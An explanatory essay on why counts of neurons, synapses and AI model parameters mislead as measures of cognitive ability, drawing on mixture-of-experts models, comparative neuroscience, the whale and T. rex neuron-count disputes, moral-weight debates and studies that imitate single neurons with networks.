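# Why counts of neurons, synapses and parameters mislead as measures of cognitive complexity

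## What do counts of neurons, synapses and parameters measure, and why are they compared?

People often judge how capable a brain or an AI model is by counting its parts. In a brain, they count neurons, the cells that carry and process signals, or synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. In an AI model, they count parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The number of these parts is the system's *element count*. People usually use it to estimate the system's *cognitive complexity*, which means the variety and difficulty of the cognitive tasks it can perform, not how intricate its structure is. The element count then serves as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for cognitive complexity, which is hard to measure.

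Most current AI models are artificial neural networks, which are built from artificial units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The weights and biases are the parameters. A thousand units that each read a thousand inputs have a million weights and a thousand biases, or 1,001,000 parameters. People usually compare parameters with synapses rather than neurons because a weight links two units roughly as a synapse links two neurons, and because parameters far outnumber units, much as synapses outnumber neurons.

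A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest design, every parameter is used for every token. Most of the largest models now use a different design called a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for one token are called active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each such layer and uses two at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. The 34 billion inactive parameters belong to the six experts in each layer that the router does not select. One expert from every such layer therefore adds up to about 5.7 billion parameters, and about 1.7 billion parameters outside the experts are used for every token. The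 computer must hold all 47 billion parameters in memory, but it does only as much arithmetic per token as it would for a 13-billion-parameter model.

*Hostages* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics by the mathematician Ernesto Mordecki, gives the usual figures for the brain and takes the number of neurons from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, uses the same range for synapses. Sebastian Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the sizes of 75 mixture-of-experts AI models. The table shows three of the largest with published weights, which let outsiders check the parameter count.

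| System | Elements | Count | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain | Neurons | about 86 billion (8.6 × 10¹⁰) | Mordecki |
| Human brain | Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Mordecki |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Parameters | 2.8 trillion (2.8 × 10¹²), 104 billion active | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Parameters | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | Raschka |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro (April 2026) | Parameters | 1.02 trillion, 42 billion active | Raschka |

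Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models. This is a serious gap, because K3's own launch page (Kimi, 2026) ranks it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Elon Musk, however, gave a figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5, double the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That puts the two earlier models at about 3 trillion. Grok 5 had still not been released in early December 2026.

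The result depends heavily on which rows of the table one compares. Kimi K3 has 33 times as many parameters as a human brain has neurons, but the brain has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters. If one counts only active parameters, that ratio rises to between 1,000 and 10,000.

### Why people use counts

If an AI model's weights are published, anyone can get an exact parameter count by adding up the sizes of the tables in the file. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, has 31,749,975,232 parameters. A test score takes more work and more trust than a parameter count does, because it depends on how the test was run. Kimi's benchmark table for K3 has many footnotes explaining which software ran each model, how much effort each setting allowed, and where a second model was used because the first had refused.

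Counts also stay comparable over decades. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Foundation Models* that today's largest networks, with about 10¹² parameters, are at least a million times bigger than those of the late 1990s. Test scores are harder to compare over that period, because hardly any test that a 1990s network could take would separate two models from 2026.

Parameter counts are objective only up to a point, because the number of active parameters depends on the counting convention. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports 3.31 billion or 3.75 billion active parameters, depending on whether the count includes the table that turns input tokens into numbers. Some newer models also run the same layers several times. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, one of them, Inkling 2 Mini, has 3.4 billion distinct active parameters but uses parameters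 5.4 billion times per token. Either number is a fair measure of the model's size when it runs. The problem is more basic for the brain, where the standard range for the number of synapses spans a factor of ten.

### What a count stands for

Writers who cite a count may be using it as evidence for any of four things, and it is better evidence for some than for others.

A count comes closest to measuring storage capacity. A network with *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, holds at most *P* × *b* bits. By this arithmetic, Wright and colleagues note that 10¹⁸ parameters of 8 bits each would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Calculating this limit requires no theory of intelligence, but the limit doesn't show how much of the space a trained network fills with anything useful.

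Forecasters and developers mostly care about ability, or cognitive complexity. To find out how these counts relate to ability, researchers have to give systems of different sizes the same tasks and see whether the larger ones do better, and by how much.

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Being able to do many things might be neither necessary nor sufficient for feeling something, such as pain. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so they can't check whether a count tracks it.

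Some people who compare the welfare of different animals use neuron counts as a rough measure of moral importance, which is how much weight a being's interests deserve when someone else's decision affects them. But no measurement can establish that weight without an ethical premise about why neurons should matter. Human adults differ in how many neurons they have, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes some people's interests matter more than others'.

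It is easy to confuse claims about storage, ability and moral status. A writer may say that a model "has reached the scale of a mouse brain" to describe its storage, and a reader may think the claim is about what the model can do or whether it deserves protection. Arguments from counts are most developed when they concern ability, and there tests can show whether they work.

### The counting argument

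The best-known of these arguments runs from the size of the brain to the size an AI model would need. Wright and colleagues put forward its strongest current form in April 2026. They are physicists and engineers who propose to build trained networks directly into a material such as nanostructured glass, so that light passing through it carries out the calculation. They think that devices of this kind might one day hold 10¹⁵ parameters, or even 10¹⁸. One of their three reasons for wanting so many is what they call "the biology counting argument". Spelled out, it goes like this:

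1. The human brain has human-level intelligence, and it has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses.
2. A synapse does at least the work of one parameter. Biological neurons also behave in much more complex ways than artificial units, so a network would need more than 10¹⁴ parameters to match the brain's resources.
3. A system with far fewer resources than the brain cannot match the brain's intelligence.
4. So human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, and the 10¹² of today's largest models are probably too few.

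Wright and colleagues do not explicitly state the premise that far fewer resources cannot suffice, but their conclusion does not follow without it. They present the conclusion only as something one can "reasonably hypothesize", and they say they do not know whether future AI will need models this large. To get from 10¹⁴ synapses to their stated range, a synapse together with its share of the neuron's complexity would have to be equivalent to anywhere from ten to ten million parameters, and they give no calculation that would narrow this down.

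Still, the argument is somewhat persuasive. Until recently the brain was the only example of general intelligence that anybody could inspect. It also uses about a quarter of the body's energy, according to a 2022 essay by the machine-learning researcher Beren, so one would expect natural selection to have removed synapses that did nothing. And over the past decade developers have repeatedly made AI models larger, which has mostly made them better. A defender of the argument might ask why the brain evolved a hundred times as many synapses if 10¹² parameters were plenty.

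### Where the argument can fail

One weak point of these comparisons is the assumption that synapses and parameters are interchangeable. *More than MACs* equates a synapse with a single multiplication to compare energy use, but calls this "undoubtedly reductive" because a real synapse releases its chemical signal at particular moments and partly at random. Beren points out that synapses are noisy and probably carry only a few bits each, but can learn on a fast and a slow timescale at once, which ordinary weights cannot. Estimates of how many parameters equal one synapse therefore differ. Beren estimates that the whole human brain is equivalent to 10 to 30 trillion parameters, which is less than one parameter per synapse on the usual count.

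Even within one brain, neurons differ so much in how many synapses they have that the region with the most neurons isn't the one with the most synapses. By Beren's figures, 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Almost all of them are granule cells, which have about five synapses each, and the cerebellum has roughly 0.5 to 1 trillion synapses in total. The cortex has only 16 billion neurons, but each has a thousand or more synapses, which makes at least 16 trillion. Beren calls the whole exercise "pretty uncertain", but the difference is large enough that the cortex would still have more synapses even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

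Artificial networks have the same problem. Extending the Indian-language model's vocabulary by 32,000 entries added 172 million parameters, because each entry needed a row of 2,688 numbers in each of two tables. One of these tables turns input tokens into numbers, and its row for a rare word is used only when that word appears in the input. A weight in an attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, is used for every token, but it adds no more to the parameter count than a single number in the rare word's row.

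The argument can also fail because a count may limit what a system can do without determining what it does. When its training began, Kimi K3 had the same 2.8 trillion parameters it has now, but they were set to more or less random values and the model could do nothing useful. Later changes to a model may not show up in the count either. Raschka's list has four versions of the earlier Kimi K2, released between July 2025 and June 2026, and they can't be told apart by their counts because each has 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active.

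The brain proves that 10¹⁴ synapses are enough for human-level intelligence, given the right wiring and a human upbringing, but not that far fewer resources cannot suffice. Even if a count sets a ceiling, a smaller system that uses its elements better could match a larger one that wastes them. The brain's high energy use is some evidence against gross waste, but evolution had to build with living cells that grow, repair themselves and sometimes die, and some of the brain's neurons and synapses may be needed only for that reason. Meanwhile, models of around 10¹² parameters already do a fair amount of expert work. Kimi reports that K3 reproduced a set of results in computational astrophysics in about two hours, work that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. This shows that this kind of work needs far fewer than 10¹⁵ parameters, though some human abilities may need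 more than these models have.

Even if larger systems do better than smaller ones within a family, a larger system from one family may not do better than a smaller one from another. A family could be a group of related animals or a series of models that one company trained the same way. The invented data below show how this can happen. Families A and B have three members each, and all six take the same test.

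| System | Elements (billions) | Test score | Score predicted from all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 1 | 40 | 45 |
| A2 | 2 | 55 | 51 |
| A3 | 4 | 70 | 57 |
| B1 | 8 | 50 | 63 |
| B2 | 16 | 65 | 69 |
| B3 | 32 | 80 | 75 |

Within each family, every doubling of the count adds 15 points. A single straight line fitted to the scores of all six systems against doublings still rises, by 6 points per doubling, with a correlation of 0.77. Yet the line ranks B1 above A3, although A3 scores 20 points higher. In three of the nine possible pairings of an A with a B, the system with the higher count has the lower score.

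If every score in family B were 45 points lower, each family would still gain 15 points per doubling, but every member of family A would now outscore every member of family B. Ranking by count would get all nine pairings between the families wrong, and the pooled trend would slope downward. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

At any given count, an A would score higher than a B. In real systems, this offset between the families could come from better training data, a better design or better wiring, and its size can't be worked out from either family's own trend. The counting argument depends on knowing that size. Even if animals with more neurons tend to be cleverer, and larger language models tend to beat smaller ones of the same make, we can't tell from those two trends how many parameters match a human brain. Measuring the offset requires testing members of both families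 on the same tasks.

Beren infers from the link between neuron numbers and the apparent intelligence of species that nature has its own fairly smooth scaling law, and sees no reason for it to stop at humans. But Beren also concedes that nobody can estimate how steep that law is, because there is no objective measure of intelligence across species.

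## Do animals with more neurons have greater cognitive ability?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks that the absolute number of neurons in certain parts of the brain predicts a species' cognitive abilities better than brain size does, with or without a correction for body size. In mammals, she counts neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception, memory and planning. Birds and reptiles lack a cortex of this kind, so she counts neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to it, or in the telencephalon, which is the pallium plus some deeper structures.

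Brain size can mislead because species pack their neurons differently. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, 2025) describes how, in most groups of mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger neurons, which lie further apart. This is largely untrue of primates, so a big primate cortex holds far more neurons than an equally heavy cortex of another mammal. For a cortex of about two kilograms, the rule for primates predicts 35.9 billion neurons and the rule for other mammals 3.4 billion. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, a gorilla's or an orangutan's 8 to 9 billion, a chimpanzee's 6 to 7 billion, a baboon's 2.9 billion and a rhesus monkey's 1.7 billion. Most people would rank these animals' abilities in roughly that order.

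Crows and parrots provide the best case for using neuron counts to measure cognitive ability. Members of the crow family do about as well as monkeys and apes on many tests, although their brains are much smaller. Olkowicz and colleagues found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to the commentary *Bird brains*. The birds also keep a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. *How smart was T. rex?* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2024) reports that members of the crow family have 0.4 to 1.2 billion neurons in the telencephalon, and that capuchin monkeys, which are skilled tool users, have 1.1 billion. A crow's ability to keep up with a monkey is therefore less surprising given their neuron counts than given their brain weights.

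### How to count a brain's neurons

Most of these numbers come from a method called the isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. The idea is to turn brain tissue into a uniform soup and count the cell nuclei in it. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues applied it to a minke whale like this:

1. They cut half of the brain into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex alone, and ground up each block in detergent. This broke the cells open but left their nuclei whole.
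2. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, shook the liquid and counted the glowing nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope. Multiplying the average density by the volume of the liquid gave the number of cells in the block.
3. They added an antibody that sticks to a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to see what share carried it.

Suppose a block makes 50 millilitres of soup with 2 million nuclei per millilitre, and 5% of the nuclei carry the antibody. The block then held 100 million cells, of which 5 million were neurons.

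Shaking the soup corrects for the uneven spread of neurons in the tissue. In the whale's grey matter, which contains most of the cortex's neurons, the density ranged from 1,177 to 4,510 neurons per milligram. But the grinding destroys every connection between the cells, so the method cannot count synapses or show how the neurons were wired.

### Why whole-brain totals fail

Herculano-Houzel's thesis depends on excluding most of the brain's neurons. The table gives the split for three large mammals. The elephant figures come from an earlier count by her group.

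| Species | Whole brain (billions of neurons) | Cortex | Cerebellum | Share in cerebellum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 86 | 16 | 70 | about 80% |
| African elephant | about 257 | 5.6 | about 251 | about 98% |
| Minke whale | 57.5 | 3.2 | 54.2 | 94% |

If cognitive ability depended on the total number of neurons in the brain, elephants would be far more capable than humans, and minke whales would be more capable than chimpanzees. Mammals usually have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, so a chimpanzee probably has 30 to 35 billion in all. If we count only neurons in the cortex, humans rank first by a wide margin, and chimpanzees have about twice as many as minke whales.

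Mammals usually have four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cerebral cortex. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues suggest that cerebellar neurons beyond this ratio serve movement and the senses rather than cognition. The elephant's ratio is 45 to one, which they have linked to its muscular trunk. The minke whale's is 17 to one, which they tentatively link to the sounds it makes. They urge caution about this second link because small bats that navigate by echo have an ordinary ratio.

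Damage to the human cortex can take away language, memory or reasoning, while damage to the cerebellum mostly disturbs movement. This is a better reason to count cortical neurons than the fact that doing so ranks humans first. Still, much of the cortex also handles the senses and movement, so some researchers now prefer to count only the neurons in its associative areas, which combine information from several sources. Each of these refinements makes neuron count a more believable proxy for cognitive ability, but requires knowing what the neurons do before counting them.

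### The whale dispute

Until 2025, whales and dolphins seemed to be the clearest counterexample to the thesis, even when only neurons in the cortex were counted. The evidence came from stereology, an older method in which researchers slice up the brain, count the cells inside small frames placed at random on the slices, and multiply the density by the volume of the tissue. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used it on ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. The neocortex, which is the main part of the cortex, had about 31 million neurons per cubic centimetre and a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, giving an average of 37.2 billion neurons. That was almost twice the number that stereologists had found in humans. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that the number of neocortical neurons can't explain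 why humans are cognitively superior to whales.

In 2024, Caspar and colleagues cited estimates of 37 billion neocortical neurons in the pilot whale and 43 billion in the killer whale. They pointed out that nothing suggests these animals match or surpass human cognition, and concluded that even immense differences in neuron number need not produce a difference in ability.

In September 2025, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reported that the minke whale has 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with the 12.8 billion estimated in a 2007 stereological study. Their count is close to the 3.4 billion expected for a cortex of that weight, based on other non-primate mammals. Extending the pattern to other species, they predict about 3 billion cortical neurons for the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the animals in the 2014 study, and 4.7 billion for the killer whale.

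Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the older figures to sparse sampling. The 2007 study sampled 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which they estimate at less than one neuron per frame. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per whale. But small samples alone can't explain the gap, because chance should put a count of 200 off by only about 7%, and too low as often as too high. The estimates for the ten pilot whales were all between 29 and 46 billion neurons, roughly ten times the new prediction or more. If these estimates are wrong, something must have biased them all upward. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that sparse sampling ignores differences in density between regions, which could inflate the estimates if the frames fell mostly on dense tissue, but they don't show that this happened.

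The new count could instead be too low. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found roughly as many non-neuronal cells as the 2007 study did, which they take as a sign that their method does not lose cells. But this check could easily miss unmarked neurons. If the antibody had failed to mark 10 billion cortical neurons, they would have been counted among the 133 billion other cells, where hardly anyone would notice them. The antibody's performance in the same animal's cerebellum is better evidence against an undercount. It marked 54 billion of 77 billion nuclei there, a normal number for a cerebellum of that weight. Other researchers have also found that the fractionator agrees with more thorough stereology.

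The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, but it comes from doubling the count for the right half of one adult male minke whale's brain. Nobody has recounted a pilot whale's neurons. Minke whales are filter feeders, whereas pilot whales and killer whales are toothed whales, which split from the filter feeders about 30 million years ago. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge that applying their result to all whales is an assumption.

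This changed the critics' minds. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (December 2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues wrote that earlier studies may have greatly overestimated the neuron numbers of whales, and withdrew the argument. Whales are therefore no longer evidence against Herculano-Houzel's thesis, but they don't yet support it. Her group's figures place them between monkeys and great apes, and confirming that would take tests that are fair to all three.

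### How clever was *Tyrannosaurus rex*?

Caspar and colleagues used the whale argument in a dispute about dinosaurs. In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had two to three billion neurons in its telencephalon, about as many as a baboon has in its cortex, and proposed that the dinosaur had "macaque- or baboon-like cognition".

No dinosaur brain survives, so researchers estimate a dinosaur's neuron count in several steps. They measure an endocast, a cast of the space inside the skull where the brain sat. They assume the brain filled some share of this space and calculate its weight. They then convert the weight into a number of neurons with a rule taken from either living birds or living reptiles, whose neurons are less densely packed than those of birds.

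Caspar and colleagues redid the estimate in 2024 with different assumptions. They argued that the brain of *T. rex* filled only 31 to 42% of the braincase, as in crocodiles, and that the reptile rule was more sensible. They also made a separate estimate from forebrain volume alone.

| Estimate for *T. rex* | Brain weight | Neurons, reptile rule | Neurons, bird rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herculano-Houzel (2023) | 202–343 g | 320–450 million | 2.2–3.3 billion |
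| Caspar and colleagues (2024), from the whole brain | 97–174 g | 245–360 million | 1.1–1.7 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues (2024), from the forebrain | not used | 133–166 million | 1.0–1.25 billion |

The highest figure in the table is about 25 times the lowest. The statistics paper *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, which used *T. rex* as a test case, attributes most of the difference between the two teams' estimates to the choice between the bird and reptile rules. Its prediction intervals span orders of magnitude even after that choice is made.

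Caspar and colleagues argue that even if we knew *T. rex* had as many forebrain neurons as a baboon, we couldn't infer that it had baboon-like abilities. Among living animals, giraffes have 1.7 billion neurons in the telencephalon, more than capuchins or crows and as many as the macaques with the highest counts, but nobody has shown that they think like macaques. Pigeons have between a sixth and a seventeenth as many pallial neurons as members of the crow family, yet match them in short-term memory and in judging numbers. Within the crow family, only two species are known to make and use tools in the wild. Both live on remote islands and have unusually straight beaks, so ecology and anatomy seem to matter more for tool use than neuron count.

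Scientists know little about what giraffes can do, so the giraffe case shows only that the inference is risky, not that it is false. The comparison between pigeons and crows is better evidence because researchers gave both birds comparable tests.

In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like* (2025), Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues found Herculano-Houzel's view somewhat reductive and doubted that anyone can estimate the neuron counts of extinct dinosaurs well. But they rejected the claim that we would learn little from such counts even if we had them.

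In their reply of December 2025, Caspar and colleagues denied ever calling neuron counts unimportant. They said that the link with ability exists but is too noisy to support inferences about behaviour. They also pointed out that body mass explains 78 to 82% of the variation in telencephalic neuron counts in mammals, and about 90% in primates. In birds it explains about 60%, but among parrots and songbirds about 88%. Even humans and ravens have about as many neurons as predicted for a primate or a songbird of their weight. If larger bodies need more neurons for the senses and for moving muscles, a large animal's high count may be a poor guide to how well it thinks.

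This is a serious problem for using the raw count, but the percentages are weaker evidence against it than they seem. They refer to logarithms of counts that differ enormously between species, and on that scale a twofold difference looks small. Humans can sit close to the primate trend line and still have about twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla, which usually weighs more. That difference might be what matters for ability.

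### Tests on living animals

The strongest direct evidence that neuron counts predict an ability comes from birds. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, compared neuron numbers for 111 species with reports of birds eating something new or finding a new way to feed (more than 4,400 reports, according to ScienceAlert's *These are the traits that make some birds smarter than others*). Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, and they tended to have brains that were large both in absolute terms and for their body size.

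The result also helps explain an older one. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, a review of birds, primates and early humans, reports that bird innovation does not track absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys are large birds with poor cognitive skills. It does track brain size corrected for body size. Researchers can identify the innovative birds from counts of pallial neurons with less correction, because these counts leave out much of the brain tissue that a large body requires.

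Caspar and colleagues know of no other study that tests the link using actual neuron counts and statistics that allow for family relationships between species. Such statistics matter because related species are not independent evidence. Ten species of crow, for example, may have inherited both their neuron counts and their habits from one ancestor. But feeding innovation is only one kind of ability, and field reports measure it imperfectly, since birds that people watch more often have more chances to be seen doing something new. Caspar and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the finding holds for other abilities or other groups of animals.

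The evidence is less clear in primates. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, a study of how well animals judge quantities, cites research that strongly linked absolute brain size to self-control and to a combined score of several abilities. Caspar and colleagues reply that attempts to replicate the effect of brain size in primates have repeatedly failed. Lemurs have small brains that are not very dense in neurons, yet they do about as well as monkeys and great apes on several kinds of task in standard tests.

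In their review *The relationship between cognition and brain size or neuron number*, which first appeared in 2023, Andrew Barron and Faelan Mourmourakis accept that neuron number correlates with particular abilities. But they call the correlations very noisy and report that they weaken as researchers include more kinds of animals. One would expect this if each group has its own offset, as in the invented families A and B above. A bird and a mammal with equal counts may differ in ability because their brains are organised differently. Barron and Mourmourakis propose studying how networks are wired, since adding a layer or a new pathway may give an animal abilities that more neurons of the same kind would not. Caspar and colleagues agree with much of the review, but say that Barron and Mourmourakis used problematic methods to reconstruct many of their neuron numbers.

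Comparing individuals of one species gets rid of the offset between groups, because all the brains share the same basic plan. If more neurons made for better thinking, one would expect to see it here too. Caspar and colleagues summarise what researchers have found:

- Breeders selected guppies for large or small brains. The large-brained fish ended up with more neurons, and they did better on cognitive tests.
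- In laboratory mice, researchers found no link between the number of neurons and performance.
- In humans there is evidence of a moderate effect, but it comes from brain scans that measure neuron numbers only indirectly, and it differs markedly between the sexes.

Differences in health, experience and motivation could easily have hidden a real effect of neuron number in the mice, because members of a species usually differ in neuron number by only tens of percent, whereas species can differ a thousandfold. The guppies are the best evidence that having more neurons helps, because the breeders changed brain size deliberately, though selection may also have changed other traits.

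A honeybee has about a million neurons, fewer than a ten-thousandth as many as the human cortex, yet Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported in 2001 that bees can learn the ideas of "same" and "different". A bee entered a Y-shaped maze past a coloured sign and found sugar water only in the arm marked with the same colour. After training, bees also matched black-and-white patterns they had never seen, and bees trained on smells could match colours. Other bees learned to pick whichever sign was different. The bees can't have relied on remembering particular signs, because they applied the rule to new ones.

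Ants also use tools, and Caspar and colleagues cite them against the idea that tool use requires some minimum number of neurons. A defender of neuron counts can fairly answer that cognitive complexity includes the variety of tasks an animal can perform, and that a bee that is good at one abstract task still has a much narrower range than a monkey. This makes it more plausible that extra neurons widen an animal's range than that any single skill needs a great many of them. The bee is also a reason to ask how much one neuron can do, which may differ a lot between species.

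### Neuron counts as moral weights

Some people also weigh the welfare of different animals by neuron count. In *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Adam Shriver considers three reasons for using counts this way and argues against the practice.

One argument for giving animals with more neurons more moral weight is that they are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver doubts both claims. The evidence above supports the first only loosely. The second is an ethical claim that many people reject, since being clever doesn't make a person's toothache worse.

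Another idea is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger pleasure and pain. Shriver replies that many versions of this idea don't fit what we know about how brains work. A brain doesn't add up a small amount of pain from each neuron, and most neurons have nothing to do with pain.

The last argument is that an animal needs a certain number of neurons to have the capacities that matter morally. Shriver finds no good evidence that neuron counts reliably predict which animals have those capacities. Even if there were such a threshold, it wouldn't justify giving an animal twice the moral weight for having twice the neurons.

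The best argument for using neuron counts is that people have to compare animals anyway. A donor who can pay for better conditions for either a thousand hens or a million farmed shrimp has to weigh them somehow, and a rough proxy is better than none. Researchers have counted neurons in more than 200 vertebrate species, and it is harder to skew a count than an intuition to favour an animal one likes. Shriver accepts part of this argument and concludes that neuron counts should not be the only proxy but can't be dismissed entirely. They could be combined in a single score with evidence about what each animal can feel and do.

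Neuron counts are a rough proxy for how much weight an animal's welfare should get, and the weights they give depend on decisions that have nothing to do with ethics, such as which neurons to count. An elephant's welfare would get three times the weight of a human's by whole-brain count, but about a third by cortical count. A pilot whale's welfare would have got almost twice the weight of a human's on the 2014 figures and would get about a fifth on the 2025 prediction, although the whale's capacity to suffer has not changed. A donor who uses neuron counts should therefore try several versions and trust only the choices that stay the same under all of them.

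## How many parameters is a synapse or a neuron worth?

To compare a brain with an AI model by their counts, we need to know how many parameters a synapse or neuron is worth. Some researchers train an artificial network to imitate a single neuron and see how large it has to be, which puts a synapse at roughly 500 parameters. Others estimate how many bits a synapse stores. Comparing that with what a parameter stores puts a synapse at one or two parameters. Better measurements wouldn't close this gap, because the two methods measure different things.

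### Imitating one neuron

An artificial unit weights each of its inputs separately. A pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, where they affect one another before they reach the cell body. Much of this interaction comes from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that pass current freely only when the voltage around them is already raised. Neighbouring synapses that are active together can therefore have a much larger effect than the same number scattered over the cell.

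Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how far a cortical neuron is from an artificial unit. They fed random input to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether the simulated cell would fire. They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network's output is higher for a random millisecond with a spike than for a random millisecond without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

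As a check, the researchers began with a much simpler simulated neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated this neuron with an AUC of 0.997. None of the standard networks they tried could imitate the cortical cell well. A temporal convolutional network, which picks out patterns over time, reached an AUC of 0.991 with seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. It also reports that one hidden layer was enough once the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, so most of the depth was needed because of those receptors.

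### The functional complexity index

The number of layers is a coarse measure, so Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a 2024 preprint, turned the test round. They fixed the network at three layers and measured how far it fell short for each neuron. Their functional complexity index (FCI) is

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

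The denominator equals 2. A neuron scores 0 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9.

The 12 simulated human cells averaged 0.38 and the 12 rat cells 0.22, and every human cell scored higher than every rat cell. But the index magnifies small differences. *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026), the data page for the published paper, shows that every AUC was above 0.99. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the network's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was about twice as large for human cells. This doesn't mean that a human neuron is twice as complex in any wider sense.

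The surface area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses also mattered, since the gap between the species shrank but didn't disappear when Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses. Human synapses pass larger currents, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Either feature alone raised the index only slightly, but together they raised it a good deal.

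The values depend on the choice of network, although the ranking of the cells hardly changed when the network had two or seven layers. The simulated dendrites also lacked the voltage-sensitive sodium and calcium channels of real ones. The comparison covers only humans and rats, which is a bigger limitation. Whales and elephants also have large neurons, and if theirs scored as high as human ones, the index would look more like a measure of cell size than a clue to human intelligence.

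### What imitation costs in parameters

The released networks give a rough estimate of how many parameters a synapse is worth. Each network's file is 59 megabytes and stores each weight in four bytes, so a network has about 15 million parameters. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the human cortex has about 30,000 excitatory synapses, which makes about 500 parameters per synapse. At 15 million parameters per neuron, the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would come to 2.4 × 10¹⁷ parameters, about 86,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

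This rate is almost certainly much too high, as the simple leaky neuron shows. The single hidden unit that imitated it took input from 100 synapses over the last 80 milliseconds, with a separate weight for each synapse at each millisecond. That is 8,000 weights, or 80 per synapse, for a neuron that a handful of numbers describes completely. The trained weights followed the neuron's simple rule, forming one fading curve for excitatory inputs and another for inhibitory ones, so nearly all of the 80 weights per synapse just specified successive points on a smooth curve.

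Many of the 15 million parameters used to imitate a cortical cell are probably wasted in the same way. The simulated cell is a set of equations that repeats the same kinds of synapse along every branch, so it can be fully described with far fewer than 15 million numbers. A model better suited to imitating it might need only a small fraction of those parameters.

### Is a neuron that is hard to imitate also more useful?

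A system can be hard to imitate without computing anything of value. The path of a leaf in a turbulent stream, for example, is very hard to predict. The index measures responses to random input, so it can't show whether the brain uses the complexity of its neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025), a review from the same group, accepts the depth of the imitating network as an index of computing power only "under certain assumptions".

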